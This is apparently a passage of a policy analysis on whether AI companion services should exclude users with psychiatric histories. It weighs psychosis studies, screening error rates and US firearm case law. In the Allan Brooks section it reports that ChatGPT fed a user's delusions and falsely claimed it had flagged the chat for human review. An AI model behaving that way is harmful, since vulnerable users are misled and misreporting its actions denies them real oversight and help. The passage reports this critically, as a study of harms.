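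Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care and kept those with a psychotic disorder diagnosis and notes that mentioned AI. In 28 of them, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

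All 73 had a psychotic disorder, and very little in their earlier history separated the people who were harmed from the rest. The groups did not differ significantly in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. If anything, the neutral users were more likely to have been in a psychiatric hospital before (14 of 17) than the users whose psychosis worsened (16 of 28).

The groups did differ in timing. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Rule A could miss many such patients, because many people in a first episode have no diagnosis of psychosis to report. Asking about any past treatment would identify more of them, since 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment at some point, including at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode. But a rule that broad would also restrict everyone who had ever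 seen a counsellor about a divorce.

Bergson and colleagues calculate that 0.013% of the hospital's mental health patients had this kind of AI-related psychosis. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure confirms the other, although Bergson and colleagues say they converge. The hospital's figure covers documented harm from chatbots over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause.

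The best source for a comparison with people who are not patients is a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). It used the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about 21 experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they are. The questionnaire placed 28% of the sample at elevated risk. These are some of the answers from the 846 who had used chatbots.

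| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 17.0% | 3.1% |

These differences are large, and a company that sells companionship should take them seriously. They don't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. The last answer also overlaps with the questionnaire, since a suspicious person is likely to be suspicious of AI too. Because the low-risk group was much larger, it still supplied 19 of the 60 people who gave that answer.

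The questionnaire also measures recent experiences, whereas Rule A is based on diagnosis. The student in a first episode could therefore score high on it while the teacher scored zero. Together with the Vanderbilt finding about first episodes, this suggests that present symptoms predict trouble better than a psychiatric history does, though neither study was designed to test that.

Clinical reviews such as *The Parallel Consultation* still treat the cause of AI-related delusions as unproven. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the delusions arise when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that agrees too readily. They list mental illness as a vulnerability, but also loneliness, stress, drug use and a poor understanding of how AI works. They add that the illness may come first and lead to the heavy use.

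A psychiatrist quoted by the University of Michigan says that avoiding chatbots is especially important for people with a clear history of suicidal thinking or attempts. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians talk with some patients about a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute illness. Doctors can reasonably give this advice on weaker evidence than a company needs before it refuses a customer, because they know the patient, the plan covers one episode, and the patient has a say in it.

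### People with no known history

Allan Brooks's is the best-documented case of a delusion that grew in conversation with a chatbot, and he would have passed Rule A. In May 2025, nearly a month of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. He later gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who describe the case without naming him, report that it began with his son's school assignment and that he had no previous psychiatric diagnosis.

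Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. The warning signs were therefore in the chatbot's messages, which a company can check without judging the user's mental state. Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support staff, they first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

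There are other cases like Brooks's. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother with no psychiatric history who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice and came to believe in beings from other dimensions. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues treated a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis or mania and came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother. She had, however, been sleeping little and taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). ADHD is a psychiatric diagnosis, so whether she had a "history" depends on how the company words its question.

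Clinicians' counts of such cases are small. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had brought on new symptoms in previously healthy people in 3 of their 28 cases. The psychologist Julia Sheffield told MindSite News, in *Chatbots May Spark Delusions Even in People With No Mental Illness*, about seven patients with chatbot-related delusions, one of whom had no history of mental illness. (Sheffield is also an author of the Vanderbilt study, so some patients may appear in both counts.)

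These counts cannot show that a status-based rule would catch about nine in ten, because psychiatric clinics mostly see people who already have psychiatric problems. News reports probably overrepresent previously healthy people, since a healthy person who loses touch with reality makes a better story. Pierre and colleagues add that "no history" in a news report may only mean that nobody had noticed the person's predisposition. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found recurring accounts of intensive use and vulnerable users in press coverage, but they could not establish cause from it. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for their 19 users, so their chat logs cannot show whether psychiatric status predicts harm either.

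If the restricted group is small, most of the harm would occur outside it, even with a much higher risk for each member. If 1% of the companion service's users have a psychotic disorder and each runs ten times the risk of everyone else, they would account for about 9% of the people harmed. At fifty times the risk, they would account for about a third.

### What restricted users would lose

A status-based rule also takes the service away from people it was helping. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, the purpose-built therapy chatbot, in US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. According to Moore and colleagues, symptoms fell significantly more in people who used Therabot than in a control group on a waiting list. Østergaard has said he is not impressed by the trials so far, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. It is still a fair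 one here, because a user whom the company refuses may also get no help.

The trial does not cover the people Rule A excludes. Its participants joined because of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, so it cannot show that a chatbot is safe or useful for someone with schizophrenia. The Danish records provide a little more evidence about that group. Among the patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, 32 had used them constructively, to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or have company when lonely, and another 20 had used them to organise practical tasks. Researchers read these notes for signs of harm, so benefits may have gone unrecorded, as harms did.

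Evidence on companionship is more mixed. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that found short-term reductions in loneliness along with addiction-like attachment and worsening symptoms. A restriction would affect many people. In a survey cited in Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, 49% of people who reported mental health issues had used chatbots for support.

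### How often a good screen is wrong

Suppose, despite all this, that the company decides to restrict people with signs of psychosis and needs to find them. It would judge a screening test by two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves alone. A company about to restrict a user needs a further figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is:

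Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ ((sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The best public figure for prevalence is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. It found such signs in 0.01% of messages. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. OpenAI warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved. They also come from automated detection, which produces false positives.

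Suppose the companion service used a screen with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be remarkably good for a psychiatric test. The screen would flag 6,300 of the 7,000 users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week and miss 700. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,993,000 users, which is 99,930 people. Only about 6% of the 106,230 flagged users would have the signs the company was looking for, and the other 94% would lose the feature by mistake.

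The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Users with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Missed | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 90% | 99% | 6,300 | 700 | 99,930 | 5.9% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 99% | 6,930 | 70 | 99,930 | 6.5% |
| 0.07% | 90% | 99.9% | 6,300 | 700 | 9,993 | 38.7% |
| 0.35% | 90% | 99% | 31,500 | 3,500 | 99,650 | 24.0% |
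| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 47.6% |

Improving the screen's specificity helps far more than improving its sensitivity, because nearly all the errors come from the large number of users who are well. Even at 99.9% specificity, most flags are wrong. The company would need a specificity of about 99.94% before half of them were right.

The fourth row assumes that a companion service attracts five times as many people with signs of psychosis as ChatGPT does. The survey by Buck and Maheux makes a higher figure than ChatGPT's plausible, but the factor of five is invented. In the last row, the company looks for anyone who has a disorder that can involve psychosis, and 1% of users are assumed to have one. Nearly half the flags are then correct, but only in the sense that the person has the disorder, so a flag on the teacher, who has been well for six years, would count as correct.

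All these figures cover one week. If the screen ran every week and its errors were random, a specificity of 99% would mean that about 41% of healthy users were wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the screen would wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as the novelist with the paranoid narrator. Fewer than 41% would be affected, but some of them would lose the feature almost permanently. This matters most under Rule B, because its mark on a user does not lapse.

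The best argument for screening is that nobody should act on a single test. Doctors use a cheap test first, then a more careful one on the people it flags. If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were entirely independent of the first's, it would confirm 5,670 of the 6,300 correct flags and only about 1,000 of the 99,930 false ones, so 85% of the remaining flags would be right.

The two checks may not make independent errors. If both use only the passage, the second may well flag the same piece of fiction that the first wrongly flagged. Human reviewers who could ask the user a question would do better, but at ten minutes a case, 106,230 flags a week would take about 440 full-time reviewers.

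### Questionnaires, and why people would not answer them honestly

A company that preferred a questionnaire would probably start with the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), who introduced it, found that a score of 10 or more had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity for major depression.

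Suppose 8% of the companion service's users have major depression. The PHQ-9 would correctly flag 704,000 of those 800,000 people and wrongly flag 1,104,000 others. The positive predictive value is about 39%, much higher than for psychosis, because depression is much more common. But the company would restrict 1.8 million people, or 18% of its users.

Most people with depression are also in no danger from a chatbot. If OpenAI's 0.15% rate held for the companion service, about 15,000 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. Even if the questionnaire flagged all of them, they would make up less than 1% of the people flagged.

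Psychosis questionnaires do worse. The cut-off that Buck and Maheux used would flag 2.8 million users if the companion service's users resembled their sample of young adults. The questionnaire is meant to pick out people for a clinician to assess, and a high score alone does not mean that someone is at clinical risk.

Published accuracy figures also come from settings where an honest answer carries no penalty and may lead to help. Under Rule A, an applicant who admits to schizophrenia loses the feature at once, while one who denies it gets access because the company cannot check. Some people will lie because they are lonely or want the product. Others will sincerely answer "no", because someone convinced that the neighbours are sending signals does not see this belief as a symptom.

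Concealment lowers sensitivity but does not reduce the number of false positives. If half the people the screen would have caught hide their symptoms, it finds 3,150 people instead of 6,300, and the positive predictive value falls from 6% to 3%. People who recognise their illness and are used to discussing it with doctors are the most likely to answer honestly, so the rule would tend to restrict patients who are managing well, like the teacher, and admit those who hide their symptoms or cannot recognise them.

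### Software that reads the chats

Instead of a questionnaire, Rule B uses software that analyzes what users write, and published tests of such software appear to show excellent accuracy. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a paper by the developers of one crisis classifier, reports a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 99% for psychosis. In their test, 94% of flags were right, a figure known as the positive predictive value.

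The classifier's 94% positive predictive value would not hold outside the test. Judging by the error counts, about one in seven test items was a genuine case of psychosis, compared with about one in 1,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users. On the companion service, the same classifier would correctly flag about 6,730 people and wrongly flag about 99,900, a positive predictive value of about 6%.

Even that depends on whether the specificity is really 99%. That estimate is based on eight false positives, and the developers give a margin of error of 98.0% to 99.5%. Across that range, the positive predictive value at the companion service would be about 3% to 12%. A test of this size also could not show that a classifier had reached 99.9% specificity, because a classifier that accurate would be expected to make less than one error on about 800 healthy items. A company that wants to rely on such a figure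 needs to test its software on many thousands of ordinary conversations, including a lot of role-play.

Real chat logs are harder to screen than test sets. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label messages from their 19 users, who had reported serious harm. On a sample of 560 judgments, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. For the two most sensitive labels, the researchers checked every flag. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Such messages would be much rarer among ordinary users, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, so their judgments are an imperfect standard too.

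Software has one advantage over a questionnaire, which is that it can analyze many messages from each person. In these logs, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. A company could therefore act only when signs recur across several conversations, which would remove many false positives caused by one odd sentence. It would remove fewer of those caused by novelists, because their narrators also recur across conversations, and it would leave a vulnerable user unprotected while the evidence built up.

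Researchers hope to find better markers in chat logs. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. One of the researchers told MDLinx, in *AI-induced psychosis*, that companies might use such markers to restrict access to chatbots. The study could show which messages tend to come before a crisis. But the markers would also have to work among millions of healthy users, and patients' logs cannot show how often those users write the same things.

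The same software could do less damage if the company used it to check the chatbot's messages, as the tools that flag ChatGPT's replies to Brooks do. If it wrongly flags a reply as encouraging a delusion, the company can have the chatbot write a more careful one, and the user loses a little of the story. Under Rule B, a user wrongly flagged as psychotic loses the feature. At a positive predictive value of 6%, the company will wrongly flag about sixteen users for every one it flags correctly.

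## How firearm law treats bans based on mental illness

Since 1968 the United States has banned some people from having guns because of their psychiatric history, and judges disagree about whether the ban may last for life. Their rulings are the closest precedent for rules like A and B, though they do not bind AI companies. Both the gun ban and these rules withhold a product from a group thought more likely to come to harm or do harm with it, and many members of the group are well.

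### The ban and its definitions

Section 922(g)(4) of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime for anyone "adjudicated as a mental defective" or "committed to a mental institution" to possess a gun or ammunition. The penalty is up to 15 years in prison. According to the Fourth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, the original offence in the Gun Control Act covered shipping and transporting guns, and Congress added possession in 1986.

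Most people with a mental disorder fall outside both groups. Someone diagnosed with schizophrenia who takes medication for it and has voluntarily spent a month in hospital may still buy a gun. ATF observes that a ban on everyone with a mental illness could cover more than 23% of American adults. The companion service's Rule A relies on diagnosis, so it is much broader than the gun ban, which requires an official decision about the particular person.

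Congress never defined "adjudicated as a mental defective" or "committed to a mental institution." ATF defined both in 1997, because a 1993 law had required the government to set up a background-check database and officials needed to know whom to list. Under ATF's definition, a person has been adjudicated if an official body has found that, because of mental illness, very low intelligence or a similar condition, they are a danger to themselves or others or lack the mental capacity to make contracts or manage their own affairs. A criminal court's finding of insanity also counts.

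Commitment, the other ground for the federal ban, usually follows a finding about risk, but the kind of risk varies by state. In West Virginia, a court must find that the person is likely to be a danger to themselves or others. Indiana also allows commitment of someone who is "gravely disabled". The federal ban applies equally to a man committed for threatening his neighbours and one committed because he could not look after himself.

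### The database and the money test

Licensed dealers check buyers against the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, a database of federal, state, local and tribal records. An exception in the health privacy rules lets certain bodies report people to it. Because the 1997 definition includes people who cannot manage their own affairs, benefits agencies ended up with lists of people who might belong in the database.

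The Department of Veterans Affairs reported veterans it had found unable to manage their payments. Since 2024, Congress has barred it from spending money on such reports unless a court has found the veteran dangerous. This restriction ran until at least the end of September 2026.

In December 2016 the Social Security Administration adopted a similar rule for people of working age who received disability benefits because of a mental disorder. The agency would report them to the database if it had decided they could not manage their payments and was sending the money to a representative instead. Congress repealed the rule in February 2017, before the agency had to start reporting. Disability rights groups and the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed it alongside gun-rights groups. The rule used trouble with money as a proxy for danger, so it could flag people who were safe with a gun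 and miss people who were dangerous. Rule A has the same weakness, since it uses a diagnosis as a proxy for being at risk from a chatbot.

ATF's May 2026 proposal would largely drop the test of whether a person can manage money, partly because the current definition does not specify the procedural protections that an adjudication needs. The "mental defective" group would consist of people with a serious, general intellectual deficit, and a mental illness would count only if it were severe enough to require a guardian. In 2014, the Justice Department had proposed broadening the definition to include people found guilty but mentally ill, but it withdrew that proposal in September 2025. The 2026 proposal keeps involuntary commitment as a separate ground, so it would not help most of the people in the court cases.

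### Getting the right back

Federal law lets a person who has recovered apply to the government to end the ban, but Congress stopped funding that procedure. Under a 2008 statute, states can run their own procedures, and when a state lifts the ban through a qualifying one, the federal ban ends too. Indiana and 32 other states have qualifying procedures. People in the remaining states can only go to court.

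Clifford Tyler of Michigan was in that position. In 1986 a court committed him for about 30 days after his wife divorced him. According to the Federalist Society's *Sixth Circuit Formerly Mentally Ill Persons May Regain Second Amendment Rights*, he then held a steady job until retirement, remarried and had no further mental health problems. A psychologist concluded that he had had a brief depressive reaction to the divorce. When he tried to buy a gun in 2011, the database blocked him. According to Midpage's *Clifford Tyler v. Hillsdale County*, he could not use the federal procedure because it was unfunded, and Michigan had none of its own.

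### From Heller to Rahimi

Tyler's lawsuit depended on *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a gun for self-defence. The Court added that it did not mean to cast doubt on "longstanding prohibitions on the possession of firearms by felons and the mentally ill", which it called presumptively lawful. No one in the case had challenged a ban based on mental illness, and the Court did not examine the history of such bans. The government relied on this remark for years to defend section 922(g)(4), although the remark refers to people who are currently mentally ill, and Tyler was not.

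In *Tyler v. Hillsdale County Sheriff's Department* (2016), the full Sixth Circuit ruled for Tyler and sent the case back to the lower court. At the time, judges in gun cases weighed the government's aim against the burden on the individual. The court found that the government had not justified a permanent gun ban, because Tyler's only psychiatric commitment was decades old and the government had no evidence that he was still a risk. Like other federal appeals court rulings, the decision binds only courts in the states that the circuit covers.

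Two other appeals courts disagreed. In *Beers v. Attorney General* (2019), the Third Circuit upheld the ban, reasoning that legislatures could historically disarm people considered dangerous because of mental illness and that a later recovery did not restore the right. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2020 because the dispute had become moot, so it is no longer binding. In *Mai v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that mental illness need not be permanent but upheld the ban regardless of a person's current mental health, relying partly on suicide rates among people released from commitment.

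*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) then barred judges from balancing public safety against the right. Instead, if the Second Amendment's text covers what a person did, the government has to show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The old and new laws need not match exactly. Courts mainly compare how and why they burden the right.

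In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the test to a gun ban for people under domestic violence restraining orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) explains why that ban survived. Early American laws allowed magistrates to demand a bond from someone who threatened violence, and punished people who menaced others with weapons. The modern ban is similar because a judge must first find a threat, and the ban lasts only as long as the restraining order. The Court also rejected the government's argument that it could disarm people merely for not being "responsible", a word the Court found too vague. That reasoning is harder to apply to a ban based on an old psychiatric commitment, because the ban is lifelong and the judge's finding may be decades old.

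### Gould and the argument for a lasting ban

James Gould of West Virginia had four involuntary commitments between 2016 and 2019. In February 2022 police found a shotgun in his home, and he pleaded guilty under section 922(g)(4) but kept his right to appeal. He brought a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid for everyone. Such a challenge fails if the law has even one valid application. In January 2026 Chief Judge Albert Diaz (2026), writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel, rejected Gould's challenge.

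In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Diaz concluded that two historical practices together show an "unambiguous history and tradition" supporting the ban. Communities in the founding era confined people whose mental illness made them dangerous, and legislatures disarmed whole groups that they considered dangerous. The court gave little weight to the lack of early laws disarming people after release from a mental hospital, because there were hardly any mental hospitals at the time.

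The court also reasoned that a hospital may release a patient without any judge deciding that the patient is no longer dangerous. It did not regard the ban as necessarily permanent, because West Virginia lets people apply to have it lifted. On this view, a commitment is a serious official finding, and it is reasonable to make the person who wants a gun show that things have changed. People with relapsing illnesses may also look well at a hearing and be very ill a year later, and a single mistake with a gun can kill someone.

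In *Gould v. United States*, the petition asking the Supreme Court to take the case, Gould's public defenders (Page, Byrne and Coleman, 2026) challenge the reliance on both historical practices. They argue that communities confined people only during an illness, and that those people could get another gun once released. They also argue that the early group bans targeted racial and religious minorities and would be illegal today. The second point is strong, because if a legislature only has to believe that a group is dangerous, the test protects hardly anyone from a legislature that is wrong or prejudiced.

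The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/6/2026* (2026). This leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision in force in its five states, but does not mean that the justices agree with it. The decision covered only the facial challenge, so a person there who has recovered can still bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the law is invalid in their particular case.

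### Hemani

Four days before refusing Gould's petition, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Hemani* (2026), a case about a related ban on gun possession by anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled drug. Ali Hemani had told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day, and prosecutors charged him with keeping a gun at home. They did not allege that his drug use had ever made him dangerous. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, held that the prosecution violated the Second Amendment. The other two agreed with the result.

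The government had compared its gun ban for drug users with early laws against "habitual drunkards", and Gorsuch found the comparison poor. Those laws applied to people who were drunk so often that they could not run their own lives, whereas the government's theory would cover a husband who regularly takes his wife's sleeping pills, an example the Congressional Research Service repeated. Many of the old laws were meant to discourage idleness or protect families from ruin, and few were meant to prevent violence. They also usually gave the person a hearing before taking away any liberty, while the drug ban applies automatically from the first day of regular use.

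Gorsuch also warned against giving the government broad power to declare any group dangerous and disarm it, because that power could eliminate the right to bear arms. This weakens Diaz's second historical practice. But the ruling leaves open prosecutions with "individualized proof" that drug use makes the defendant a danger to themselves or others, and Congress may still act against particular drugs that carry a special risk.

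The mental health ban is easier to defend than the drug ban in one respect, because a commitment usually involves some kind of hearing. The ban's weakness is that the hearing concerned the person's condition at the time, which may have changed since.

### Rose: danger in the present

The Seventh Circuit addressed that weakness on 2 July 2026. In September 2009 an Indiana court committed Jonathan Rose to a mental hospital, which released him the following January. In 2022 he bought several guns, telling each dealer that he had never been committed. Other dealers turned him away because of the commitment, and mismatched birthdates in public databases seem to explain why some sales went through. Prosecutors charged him with possessing the guns and lying to the dealers. The trial judge dismissed the possession charges, reasoning that the ban could not apply to someone no longer mentally ill.

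Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted much of that reasoning in *United States v. Rose* (2026). The *Heller* remark concerns people who are ill now, but section 922(g)(4) covers everyone who has ever been committed, including people who recovered and people committed by mistake. In *Rahimi*, the Supreme Court wrote in the present tense about people who "present a credible threat to the physical safety of others". The historical laws that prosecutors cited disarmed people only during a commitment or a continuing illness, not for life after a temporary one. The ban is still valid in many cases. Easterbrook gives the example of a man acquitted of murder by reason of insanity who is still detained and dangerous.

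The government argued that a commitment at least creates a presumption of continuing danger, even after more than ten years. Easterbrook thought this might work if the person could rebut the presumption with evidence of good health, and prosecutors then had to prove their case. But the statute does not allow this, because its ban depends only on the person's past.

Indiana's relief procedure did not fill the gap because it is too hard to use. An applicant has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are not a danger to themselves or others, that they are unlikely to endanger public safety, and that lifting the ban would not be contrary to the public interest. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not". Even an applicant who proves that they are harmless can lose if the judge thinks the public interest favours keeping them disarmed. The court therefore had to assume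 that many fully recovered people in Indiana remain banned. It did not strike down the procedure, and states remain free to design their own, but a procedure like this cannot save a ban that is otherwise too broad.

West Virginia's procedure, which Diaz relied on in *Gould*, has nearly the same conditions. The two courts agree that the ban is valid on its face and that an individual might still challenge it successfully, but they disagree over whether a discretionary relief procedure makes the ban temporary.

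But Rose did not win his case. The trial judge had heard no evidence and had assumed Rose was healthy because the charging papers did not say otherwise. Easterbrook replied that an indictment need not anticipate a constitutional defence. A defendant who brings an as-applied challenge has at least the burden of production, meaning he must offer some evidence that he is no longer dangerous. Prosecutors can then answer with evidence about him as an individual. The court did not settle who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

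On Rose's present condition the record was almost empty. Easterbrook listed seven unanswered questions:

1. Why did the court commit him in 2009: because he was dangerous, or because he was gravely disabled?
2. Do doctors regard his condition as lifelong, long-term or short-term, and did treatment work?
3. Why did the hospital release him: had he improved, or had a legal time limit run out?
4. Has he seen a mental health professional recently, and with what result?
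5. If his health depends on medication, is he taking it?
6. What did he tell the Social Security Administration when he applied for disability benefits?
7. What did that agency find about his mental condition when it granted them?

The last two questions are awkward for Rose because he receives disability benefits for mental problems and has not told the agency of any improvement. The court therefore had to assume that his condition continues. He cannot deny in court that he is dangerous while telling an agency that he is. The trial judge may now hold a hearing on all seven questions.

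The first question may matter more than Easterbrook's list suggests. The checked boxes on the 2009 order describe Rose as gravely disabled and a danger to himself. Easterbrook, following *Rahimi*, wrote mostly about danger to others, but the *Hemani* majority also mentioned danger to oneself. It is unclear whether a risk of suicide alone can justify disarming someone for years. An AI companion service has the same problem, because most of the harm at issue is to its own users.

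### After Rose

The law firm McGuireWoods, in its alert *Seventh Circuit Deepens Circuit Split on Firearm Ban*, expects the disagreement to make Supreme Court review more likely. No such review was imminent in September. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 9/8/2026* (2026) sorted the 56 gun cases on the list for the justices' first conference of the term into categories. Thirty-nine cases concerned felons, and no category covered the mental health ban.

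In November 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which had ruled for Tyler ten years earlier, upheld the ban for people "adjudicated mentally defective", according to *Sixth Circuit Upholds Gun Prohibition for 'Mentally Defective' Individuals* (Knighton, 2026) on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. If that description is exact, the ruling concerns the half of the statute that was not at issue in Tyler's case, and his victory may be unaffected. News reports sometimes use "mentally defective" loosely for both halves, so a lawyer relying on the ruling should first check which half the court addressed.

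Courts are also still working out how present danger must be proved. In drug cases after *Hemani*, the Eighth Circuit has let judges decide after the fact, on the balance of probabilities, whether a defendant was dangerous. Reason's *The 8th Circuit lets the government retroactively repair unconstitutional gun cases* (2026) reports on a petition arguing that this violates the Fifth Amendment. An individualized assessment made years later by a judge who already knows about the charge protects people less than one made before the ban takes effect.

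### If a state ordered AI companies to exclude people

Suppose a state legislature followed Rule A and required every companion service to withhold long-memory role-play from people with a disorder that can involve psychosis. The Second Amendment would not apply, so courts would not use its historical test. The main claims against the law would be equal protection and free speech, and one is much stronger than the other.

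The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause limits how states may classify people. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The Supreme Court held that a law singling out people with intellectual disabilities needs only a rational relationship to a legitimate government purpose. This test is more lenient than the one for classifications by sex, and race triggers the strictest review. Courts have generally reviewed laws about mental illness the same way as laws about intellectual disability. In 1993 the Court added that a legislature may act on reasonable speculation, without any data, and that the challenger must disprove every plausible justification.

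The Supreme Court struck down Cleburne's permit requirement for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The city cited the neighbours' attitudes, a flood plain and crowding, but it let nursing homes, fraternity houses and apartment blocks open in the same area without a permit. The same concerns applied equally to those buildings, which left prejudice as the only explanation.

The chatbot law would probably survive this test. The state could cite the Danish and Vanderbilt records of patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, and a legislature could rationally worry about such cases even though neither study shows that the diagnosis raises the risk. A challenger would have a stronger case if the law restricted more than its purpose justified, for instance by keeping the teacher with bipolar disorder from planning lessons with a chatbot, or if legislators had spoken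 of mentally ill people with contempt.

A free speech claim is more promising because the state would have to prove more. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Role-play is fiction, and a law aimed at emotionally engaging conversation might well count as content-based.

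Even the milder test would be hard to pass. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites used by minors. The Court assumed the law was content-neutral and still found it burdened far too much lawful speech. It suggested that the state could instead forbid specific conduct, such as contacting a minor. A ban on people with schizophrenia would restrict people who, unlike those convicted offenders, have done nothing wrong, and the state would have an obvious narrower alternative in a conduct-based law like Rule C.

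Under the stricter test, the state would also need better evidence than researchers now have. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to minors partly because the studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. Most research on chatbots and psychosis has the same limitation.

The state could reply by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court applied the milder test to a Texas law on age checks for pornographic websites and upheld it. But minors have no constitutional right to that material, and an adult with a psychiatric diagnosis has the same right to read and write fiction as anyone else. The state could also argue that a chatbot's output is not speech, though what the user types would still be speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character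 Technologies* was not prepared to hold that the output is speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech.

Due process would probably protect users less. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a man on Connecticut's sex offender registry had no right to a hearing on whether he was currently dangerous, because the law listed him for his conviction alone. A law excluding everyone with a diagnosis would likewise make current risk irrelevant, so a user might at most get a hearing on whether they had the diagnosis.

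European human rights law is stricter about such laws. Alajos Kiss automatically lost his vote when a Hungarian court placed him under partial guardianship because of manic depression. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary could not do this without a judge assessing his individual case, and that states need very weighty reasons to restrict the rights of people with mental disabilities. Access to a chatbot matters less than a vote, but a law restricting it by psychiatric status would be harder to defend in Strasbourg than under *Cleburne*.

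### What a private rule can borrow

If the company adopts Rule A voluntarily, the teacher cannot bring any of these constitutional claims. The gun cases can still help the company test its rule, because they show which features judges look for in a ban even when the product is a weapon.

| | Gun ban | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commitment or adjudication | Self-reported diagnosis | Software's inference of a disorder | Listed signs in the current chat |
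| Official finding about the person | Yes | No | No | No |
| Concerns the present | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| How it ends | State relief or a court challenge | No procedure | Someone revises the inference | The pause ends |

Like the gun ban, Rules A and B can outlast the reason for them, which is the ban's main defect. They also lack its main safeguard, an official finding. Rule C has no official finding either, but it does not outlast its reason.

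The comparison has limits. A gun can kill a stranger in seconds, which favours caution in gun cases. But losing a role-play feature is a smaller loss than losing a constitutional right, so a company could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government must have. The company also knows much less about the person. If the teacher appealed, it could not answer the first five of Easterbrook's questions, adapted to her illness, without asking for her medical records. It would be asking a customer to prove that she is well, roughly as Indiana asks of its applicants, before restoring a role-play feature.

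## What the firearm restrictions achieved

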